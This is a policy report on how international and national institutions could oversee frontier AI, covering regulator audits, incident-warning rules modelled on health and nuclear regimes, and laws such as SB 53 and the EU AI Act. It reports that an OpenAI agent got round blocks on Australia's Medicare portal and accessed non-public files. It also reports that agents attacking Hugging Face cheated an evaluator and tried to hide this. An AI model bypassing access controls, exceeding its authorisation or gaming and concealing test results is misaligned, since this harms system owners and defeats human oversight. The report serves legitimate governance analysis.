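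Supporters can reply that a regulator's most important duties change much more slowly. Whatever the models can do, it will still need enough qualified staff, access to companies' safety tests and the power to stop a release. An auditor could check all of that today. Technical limits could go in a separate document that experts revise more often, and Trager and colleagues expect the limit on training to need regular adjustment. But a certificate would mean little unless regulators also had tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities.

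### What if the United States or China failed?

Costa Rica's representative said at the Global Dialogue that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China also had about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

The threat of losing certification would be weaker against the United States in AI than it was against Thailand in aviation. Thailand needed access to the American market much more than Americans needed Thai airlines. If the AI organisation refused to certify the United States, its other members would have to give up many of the best AI products, and they would probably ignore the decision or leave the organisation. Chip restrictions would not help much either, because American companies design most of the chips.

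Trager and colleagues reply that both powers want to prevent catastrophes and to stop small groups from using AI to threaten them. They suggest that the organisation could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for leaders in nuclear technology. A smaller group of like-minded countries could also start without waiting for everyone.

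Supporters can add that the United States and China already belong to both ICAO and the FATF, and have let other countries' experts evaluate their controls on money laundering. Either country might therefore accept an audit of its AI regulator sooner than foreign inspectors in its laboratories. But governments accept audits more easily when nobody can do much about a bad result. A group of other countries could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, which might influence American and Chinese companies if those markets were large enough, but the group would have little influence over models that the companies used only internally.

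Import restrictions would also be harder to enforce than flight bans. A government can see an aircraft land, but it may not know that developers used an uncertified country's AI to write part of a software product. Anyone can also download an open-weight model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their plan is more realistic for large companies that sell AI services openly, because they have contracts and customers to lose.

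Poorer countries could again bear much of the burden. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the Global Dialogue's figures, so many would start without a certificate and could lose access to chips they need. Trager and colleagues would let such countries ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would cost less than building a full regulator.

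ICAO already provides some help of this kind. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved its significant safety concern. An AI organisation could also exempt countries with no large data centres or AI developers from most requirements, since their regulators would have little to oversee.

### Would auditors see what laboratories do?

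An auditor could approve a country's AI law without learning anything about how its companies behave. A review of licensing rules, for example, would not have revealed the failures in training and containment behind the Hugging Face incident. ICAO's figures suggest that this is a general problem, since governments do much better at passing aviation laws than at resolving safety problems.

The FATF judges results as well as laws, and it has put more weight on results in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. A UN body auditing AI regulators could do the same by sampling each regulator's cases. For each model, it could check whether the regulator saw the safety test results before release, whether its staff repeated any of the tests, and what happened when they found a problem. A regulator that had never delayed a release or questioned a company's results would need to explain why.

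The concentration of AI development makes penalties difficult, but it would make these audits easier. ICAO has to spread its auditors over 193 countries, while an AI organisation could make annual visits to the few regulators that oversee frontier developers.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that the organisation, or a leading state, could monitor companies directly, and that some countries might have to accept this in return for access to chips. Direct monitoring would bring back the problem of secrecy, and Trager and colleagues expect it to be controversial. Without it, the auditors would depend on what the national regulator knew. If a company misled its regulator, or if national law gave the regulator no right to see internal tests, the auditors would probably miss the danger too.

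## How would warnings of AI incidents reach other countries?

When an AI agent is breaking into computers, someone who knows about it has to tell the countries it could reach, because an audit every year or two would come too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in September 2026 that a local failure of an AI agent could spread across national borders, but no global treaty requires a state to warn others about such a failure.

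General international law gives limited support for a duty to warn other countries. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships, partly because it had not warned them of mines in its waters. A state that knew of a dangerous AI incident on its territory might have a similar duty, though no court has ruled on this. The UN has also run a directory of contacts for cyber incidents since May 2024, but governments join voluntarily and don't have to contact anyone. Some national laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to national regulators, and the OECD's incident monitor collects cases that journalists have already reported.

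### How Australia found out

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers used an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model was repeatedly blocked on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found ways around the blocks. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

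The portal holds figures on matters such as spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual. OpenAI also found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). The company said the exposure involved aggregate data and file names (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

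The warning took much longer than the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, alerts the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 19–20 September | Albanese learns of the incident | 93–94 |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

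OpenAI says it notified officials after discovering the activity, but the public accounts do not establish when it discovered it. The 84 days could therefore reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both. A reporting deadline would fix only slow reporting. To detect incidents sooner, companies would have to check regularly what their agents have done.

Another five days passed before Australia's own cyber specialists heard about the email. Albanese called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and set up a taskforce to examine whether the government's procedures suit AI incidents.

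### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every state, and the present version took effect in 2007. When a national health authority hears of an urgent event, it has 48 hours to assess it with a decision instrument, which consists of four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
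4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. Each state must also keep a contact office that the WHO can reach at any time, which is better than a public mailbox.

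The WHO can follow up news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a state to notify it. It can ask the state to confirm a report, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments, but it cannot punish a state for staying silent.

COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in both the warning and the response. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The virus's genome became public on 11 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared it by 22 January. Many governments then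 did little throughout February, so an earlier warning might not have helped them much.

WHO members amended the rules in June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and agreed that governments should pay particular attention to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. They kept the 24-hour deadline, and there is still no penalty for missing it.

The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them in time. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy were among the states that rejected them. US officials objected that the changes would give the WHO too much influence over national health policy. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and may no longer consider itself bound even by the older rules. The US government, which would have the most companies to report on, would raise the same objection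 to an AI rule that depended on an international office.

### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

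The duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible for the facility must immediately inform, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then supply whatever information could help them limit the damage. The state must also report private operators' accidents. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

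States have hardly ever used the convention formally, mainly because few accidents send dangerous amounts of radiation abroad. The state where an accident happens is also the first to judge whether it could matter to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release.

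Other countries can often detect a nuclear accident or an outbreak that a government hides, because radiation sets off sensors and infected travellers fall ill. Europe, for example, knew about the ruthenium release. But an AI agent that enters a foreign database may look like any other user. When an agent entered an Australian database, Australia learned about it from the company that had sent the agent.

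### What the United States and China agreed

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). They also agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to meet next in November.

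The American version, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, so the different wording doesn't seem to narrow the agreement.

Both statements contain an agreement to set up a channel, but neither defines an incident, sets a deadline, names an office to contact or creates a duty to warn. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the original proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security, but the published texts omit that limit.

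On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

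| | Disease outbreaks | Nuclear accidents | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning | Two of four questions answered yes | A release that could matter for another state's safety | An "AI incident", undefined |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the assessment | Immediately | None published |
| Who receives it | The WHO, which can inform other states | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
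| Penalty for silence | None | None | None published |

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, warns that when governments deeply mistrust each other, they could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead of an Australian one, officials in Beijing might have suspected American espionage. A prompt call from Washington would have given them another explanation to check.

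A crisis hotline can carry a warning only if the other country answers. According to ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect him. China had also suspended several dialogues after a senior US politician visited Taiwan in 2022. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that such contacts last longer when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in them. They recommend a standing dialogue on AI incidents that draws on the two militaries' experience of talks about safety at sea.

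The agreement has two larger gaps. First, neither published statement requires companies to tell their own governments about incidents, so a government may not know about an incident it should pass on. Second, the other 191 UN members are not part of the channel, so it would not have helped Australia. The United States seems unlikely to support a wider version soon. On the day Albanese made his disclosure, a White House adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

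### A hypothetical: the 24-hour rule in summer 2026

Suppose that rules like those for disease had applied to AI in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that companies had 24 hours to tell their own government about a serious incident. The government would have had 48 hours to assess the incident and another 24 to notify an international body. If everyone met the deadlines, a warning would have reached that body within four days.

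Hugging Face was in a position to detect the attack first, but not to identify whose system was responsible. OpenAI had the records that could show whose it was. Both are American companies, so the duty to notify other countries would have fallen on the US government. The incident would have passed the test for notification even if US officials had considered the damage minor. It was unusual, and it could have spread abroad because people worldwide download models from Hugging Face.

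The date of the warning would have depended on what started the clock.

| Hypothetical start of the clock | Latest date for a warning | What the warning would have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May: OpenAI notices its agents breaking rules internally | 4 June | Arrives 14 days before the Medicare incident and 37 days before the attack on Hugging Face |
| 11 July: Hugging Face detects the attack on the day it happens | 15 July | Arrives 6 days before the public learns of OpenAI's role, but cannot name the source |
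| 21 July: OpenAI concludes that its own models were responsible | 25 July | Arrives 4 days after OpenAI's public announcement |

The third case shows that a warning sent under a 24-hour rule can arrive later than a press release. Such a rule would help most if companies also had to report serious rule-breaking that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, as in the first case. The first case assumes that OpenAI was monitoring its agents closely enough in May to notice the rule-breaking. A rule modelled on the nuclear convention might not have applied in May, because OpenAI could have argued that nothing was likely to leave its systems.

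A warning on 4 June would have let other governments tighten access to public portals and ask OpenAI which foreign systems its agents were using. A warning on 25 July would have come too late to prevent either intrusion, but it would have let Australia search its records for OpenAI's agents 47 days before the email arrived.

Australia could also have started that search on 21 July, when OpenAI's role became public. An official warning would therefore need to contain more than the news did, such as the network addresses the agents used, the times they were active and the techniques they tried. Countries with few cyber specialists would need help to use these details. Other countries would also have depended on OpenAI or the US government to shut the agents down, because the agents ran on computers under OpenAI's control.

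### Why companies and governments keep quiet

A company that reports an incident can lose customers and face lawsuits, which it might avoid by hiding the incident. If a report would cost the company $10 million and a discovered cover-up would cost $30 million, hiding the incident is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the law reduced the cost of a prompt report to $3 million, hiding would be cheaper only when that chance was below one in ten. Raising the cost of a discovered cover-up to $100 million instead would have the same effect, but a heavy penalty also gives a company that has already missed the reporting deadline more reason to keep hiding the incident.

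Governments may hesitate to report AI incidents if other countries could penalize them for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Officials may also hide bad news from their own superiors. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new disease, which gave other doctors a reason to say nothing.

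Rivalry makes governments even more reluctant to report AI incidents. A warning about an agent that escaped its test environment also reveals what a company is building and how well the company can control the agent. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that obstacles to the US–China channel include mistrust, competition, and American accusations that China steals AI technology.

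Aviation shows how protection from blame can encourage reports. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976, NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for aviation, which removes names from the reports. The regulator waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

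In 2001 Denmark made aviation incident reports compulsory as well as confidential, and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the following year, up from about 15 in the year before the change. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures can't show which mattered more, but they suggest that hundreds of problems a year had gone unreported.

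AI companies could receive similar protection, but full anonymity would defeat the purpose of an urgent warning, because a government searching its systems for an agent has to know which company's agent to look for. One solution is to send the technical details to threatened countries immediately and share the account of who made which mistake only with investigators, in confidence. The health and nuclear rules already allow some information to remain confidential.

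Protection from blame would also be hard to defend if it left victims without compensation or covered a company that had waited for months. Albanese's government is taking advice on whether OpenAI's agent broke Australian law and whether to refer the matter to the police. Other companies might conclude from this that they should say nothing. Protecting only those that report quickly would give them a reason to come forward early. Under a ten-day limit like the one for American pilots, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have qualified for protection only if the company had discovered the intrusion on or after 31 August.

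## Which laws must national governments pass themselves?

A government can warn others about an AI incident only if it knows about it, and companies may stay silent unless a law requires them to report. International findings do not bind companies, so OpenAI did not have to change anything when the Scientific Panel criticised its cybersecurity in September 2026. Even a binding treaty would normally bind only states, so each government would still have to pass a law for the companies on its territory.

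Some of these laws are passed above or below the national level. The European Union legislates for its 27 members. In the United States, Congress has not agreed on a law for frontier models, but some states have passed their own.

### From a finding to a legal duty

A finding can bind a company only after a legislature turns it into a legal duty. A regulator then needs a way to learn whether the company is complying, and someone must be able to penalise it if it isn't.

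California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has gone through most of this process. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group reported in June 2025. According to the California State Assembly, a narrower bill, SB 53, was intended to carry out the group's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

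Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings forum said SB 53's reporting rules also draw on the International AI Safety Report. An international assessment therefore helped shape a binding law only eight months after its first edition. But legislators had introduced SB 53 three weeks before that edition appeared, so they had already decided to legislate when the assessment gave them evidence they could use.

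Evidence about compliance takes longer. California's first official summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, about two years after the international report.

### What the main laws require

Most of the laws that deal with frontier models define them by the number of operations used in training.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
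| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Normally above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
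| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | Above 10²⁶ operations | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the public, with no computing threshold | One to four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents, under separate rules | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue. The Californian fine would do little to deter such a company from hiding an embarrassing test result, although fear of publicity might.

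The laws also produce different kinds of evidence.

| Law | Risk assessment | Safety plan | Government access to models or records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Documents available to the regulator | Regulator may test the model | Protected |
| California | Required of large developers | Published | No power to test | Protected if they work on serious risks |
| New York | Required of large developers | Published | No power to test | No provision in the act |
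| South Korea | Required, with results sent to a ministry | No duty to publish | Ministry may investigate suspected violations | No provision in the act |
| China | Required before many public launches | No duty to publish | Regulators may inspect and demand explanations | No specific protection for AI staff |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations in training. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents or examine the model itself, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for reporting, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity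 breach.

In July 2026 the EU delayed another part of the act, its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. For uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Products such as medical devices got 12 more months. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment rolled back no rules already in force, so the duties for general-purpose models remain. The amendment also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

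The delay will still leave gaps in the evidence about everyday harms. Companies that supply high-risk systems will eventually have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Until then, researchers studying how often hiring software goes wrong will have to rely mostly on lawsuits, news reports and voluntary disclosures.

South Korea's AI act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is so small that compliance will depend mainly on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

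China's rules of August 2023 require a security assessment before a company launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Much of this assessment concerns political content, but Tanner and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now also appear in Chinese AI law. The 2023 rules do not cover research models that the public cannot use, so they could miss dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory.

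### What a developer must send to California

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, and only they face the $1 million penalty. The table shows who receives each document from the developer, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

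| Document | Who receives it | Can a foreign government or UN body get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed every year | The public | Yes |
| Transparency report for each new model | The public | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | The act does not provide for it |
| Report on a critical safety incident | The same office | They are not among the listed recipients |
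| Warning of imminent danger to life | The police or another suitable authority | The act does not say |
| Yearly anonymised summary of incidents | The governor and legislature | Yes, if California publishes it |

The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other Californian agencies and the federal government. The list includes no foreign regulator or international body. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the Scientific Panel could not get them by filing a request.

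The quarterly summaries are even harder to get. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and the act does not list them among the reports that the office may forward. Yet they could be the most useful documents for an international assessment, because they cover models that nobody outside the company has used, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

A developer could send its own reports to the Scientific Panel, since SB 53 does not forbid it. An employee who did so without permission would take a much greater risk. The act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to the UN.

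New York's law allows wider sharing. The State Senate's text lets the new oversight office send both incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a term it does not define. A foreign regulator might qualify, but a panel of independent experts probably would not. The EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but it does not mention UN bodies. Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

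The evidence these laws produce therefore mostly stays where it is collected. Legislatures could add a UN-affiliated body to the permitted recipients if it met the same confidentiality standard. The Scientific Panel would first need secure systems and strict rules on conflicts of interest, especially for members who work at AI companies. US states would face a further obstacle because the Constitution requires Congress to consent to formal agreements between a US state and a foreign power.

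For now, the federal government is the only recipient on California's list that conducts diplomacy. It could use a Californian report to warn China through the new channel for AI incidents, or to warn Australia, but SB 53 does not require it to warn either country.

### Would the law have covered the incidents of 2026?

A reporting deadline is useful only if the event counts as an incident. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

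- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

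The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal probably meets none of these conditions. No injuries are known, the damage was small, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI. The company could therefore have waited 84 days to tell Australia without breaking SB 53's reporting rule. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied either, because the state's law uses the same definitions.

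The agents in the Hugging Face incident fit the last definition better. During tests of their hacking skills, not their honesty, they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI could still have argued that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company would have made the first judgement itself.

A broader trigger, like the one for disease outbreaks, would probably have covered both events, but it would also have produced more reports of minor incidents, which regulators would need staff to sort through.

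Lawsuits can reveal information that reporting laws miss. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, a class action accused OpenAI of breaking a California computer fraud law. If the case goes far enough, a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records, although the court might keep some confidential.

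### Washington's voluntary approach

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that this access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so other countries are unlikely to see the results.

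The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, therefore calls the programme "voluntary" in name only.

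The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes Trump on many issues, but the order of events supports its argument. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its market will find it hard to refuse a request. The group also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified. It mainly objects that the president acted without published standards or clear authority from Congress.

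The episode shows that a national government can take a model off the market within days, which no UN body could do. Such action contributes much less to shared risk analysis, because outsiders cannot see the evidence or the standard that officials applied. The White House has kept its evaluation framework private, and smaller AI companies object that this may give others a head start (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an explanation of how developers could appeal (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

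The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI safety institute, tests models under separate agreements with developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and already had ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

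CAISI therefore has better access to American models than the regulators in California or New York, but its position is less secure. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the government renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its own policies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had no permanent legal basis as of May and that one director lost the job after four days. A later administration could close CAISI or change its task without asking Congress to repeal a law. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether CAISI's tests would use the executive order's 30-day access.

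On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of directors to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

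The promised outside audit could produce new evidence, but its value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair, because an auditor that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient.

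California's SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable, because it penalises large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the promised audit into its framework and then skipped it, the state's Attorney General could sue. A company could avoid this by leaving the audit out of its framework.

Federal law can also override California's SB 53, as can a developer's contract with a federal agency if the contract strictly conflicts with the act. A confidentiality clause in such a contract could therefore keep some information from California.

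### What countries without a frontier developer can do

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate. They can still set conditions for selling AI in their countries, though they can't order a foreign company to open its laboratory. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Foreign developers of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps documents ready for the AI Office. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

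Small countries have more influence over developers if they pass the same law. Suppose complying with one country's safety law costs a developer $5 million a year, but its sales there earn only $2 million. The developer would do better to leave. If ten such countries passed the same law and accepted the same documents, the developer would earn $20 million for the same $5 million cost, and would have good reason to stay.

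Slovenia, with about two million people, benefits from EU membership in this way. Its communications regulator, AKOS, publishes guidance on the shared rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, for example, explains new bans on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Slovenia alone could hardly make OpenAI hand over safety documents, but the AI Office can do so on behalf of all 27 members.

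Governments outside such a bloc can still use several ordinary legal powers:

- They can make test results and prompt warnings a condition of government contracts.
- They can apply their laws on computer crime and liability to foreign companies, as Australia is considering after the Medicare intrusion.
- They can require their own agencies, hospitals and banks to report AI incidents to a national office.

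The last measure does not depend on a developer's cooperation. It could also have shortened the delay within the Australian government after OpenAI's email arrived. If many countries collected such reports in a similar form, the Scientific Panel would have evidence that did not come from AI companies.

Countries that depend on foreign models may be reluctant to impose conditions. After the US government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Chinese models give buyers an alternative, but not necessarily better information about safety.

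### Do different laws burden companies or test alternatives?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and complained about hurdles from US state legislatures (CGTN, 2026). The Trump administration has acted on similar views with an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge US state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that the federal government can also reduce broadband funding for states with such laws.

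The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state laws on AI.

Differences between jurisdictions' laws create extra work for AI companies. A company could have to report a single serious incident to the EU, California, New York and, if it operates there, China, each with its own definitions and deadline. Its lawyers would have to study the rules while its engineers were still trying to stop the incident.

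California's and New York's AI laws burden developers less than critics imply. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can prepare each document once. Both also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard if the regulator has approved it. Most AI companies are exempt because they have never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

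New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, with a fine of $1,000 for each day it is missing, and to pay a share of the oversight office's costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These costs are minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Harmonising laws can reduce paperwork, but it can also weaken protection. New York weakened its law to bring it closer to California's, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

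The argument for letting laws differ is that governments can learn from one another. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other US states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But officials may not be able to tell whether faster reports are less accurate by comparing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one. Both laws cover almost the same companies, which will probably prepare one report for the earlier deadline. That would also make it hard to tell which law had changed their behaviour.

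Governments would learn more from larger differences between laws. The EU can test models itself, while California relies more on published plans and whistleblowers. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would add independent checks on whether developers comply. If one method repeatedly exposed problems that the others missed, legislatures elsewhere would have good reason to copy it.

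Such comparisons require regulators to record incidents in the same way. Participants in the Brookings forum said New York and California have coordinated their definitions for this reason. Other governments could keep different duties and penalties but agree on a common reporting form, which would also reduce companies' paperwork. A UN-affiliated body could draft the form without any power over companies, but each government would have to require companies to use it.

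## Do government awareness campaigns about risk work?

Governments also inform the public about AI risks directly, because laws on AI companies do little for someone who gets a phone call in a cloned voice, and because voters need to know something about the risks to judge those laws. Governments have three aims in doing this, and a campaign that achieves one may do nothing for the others.

| Aim | Typical message | Sign that it worked |
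|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | If a relative calls asking for money, hang up and ring a number you know | People lose less money to scams |
| General AI literacy | A chatbot can state something false fluently | People catch more of its mistakes |
| Judging policy | Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is | People know what is established and what isn't, whichever policy they prefer |

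National AI campaigns are new, so most of the good evidence comes from campaigns about health, driving and false news.

### What health campaigns changed

In 2004 Snyder and colleagues combined the results of 48 health campaigns in the United States. The average correlation between a campaign and people's behaviour was 0.09, which means roughly eight or nine more people in every 100 did what the campaign asked. The correlation was higher for seat belt campaigns (0.15) and lower for smoking campaigns (0.05).

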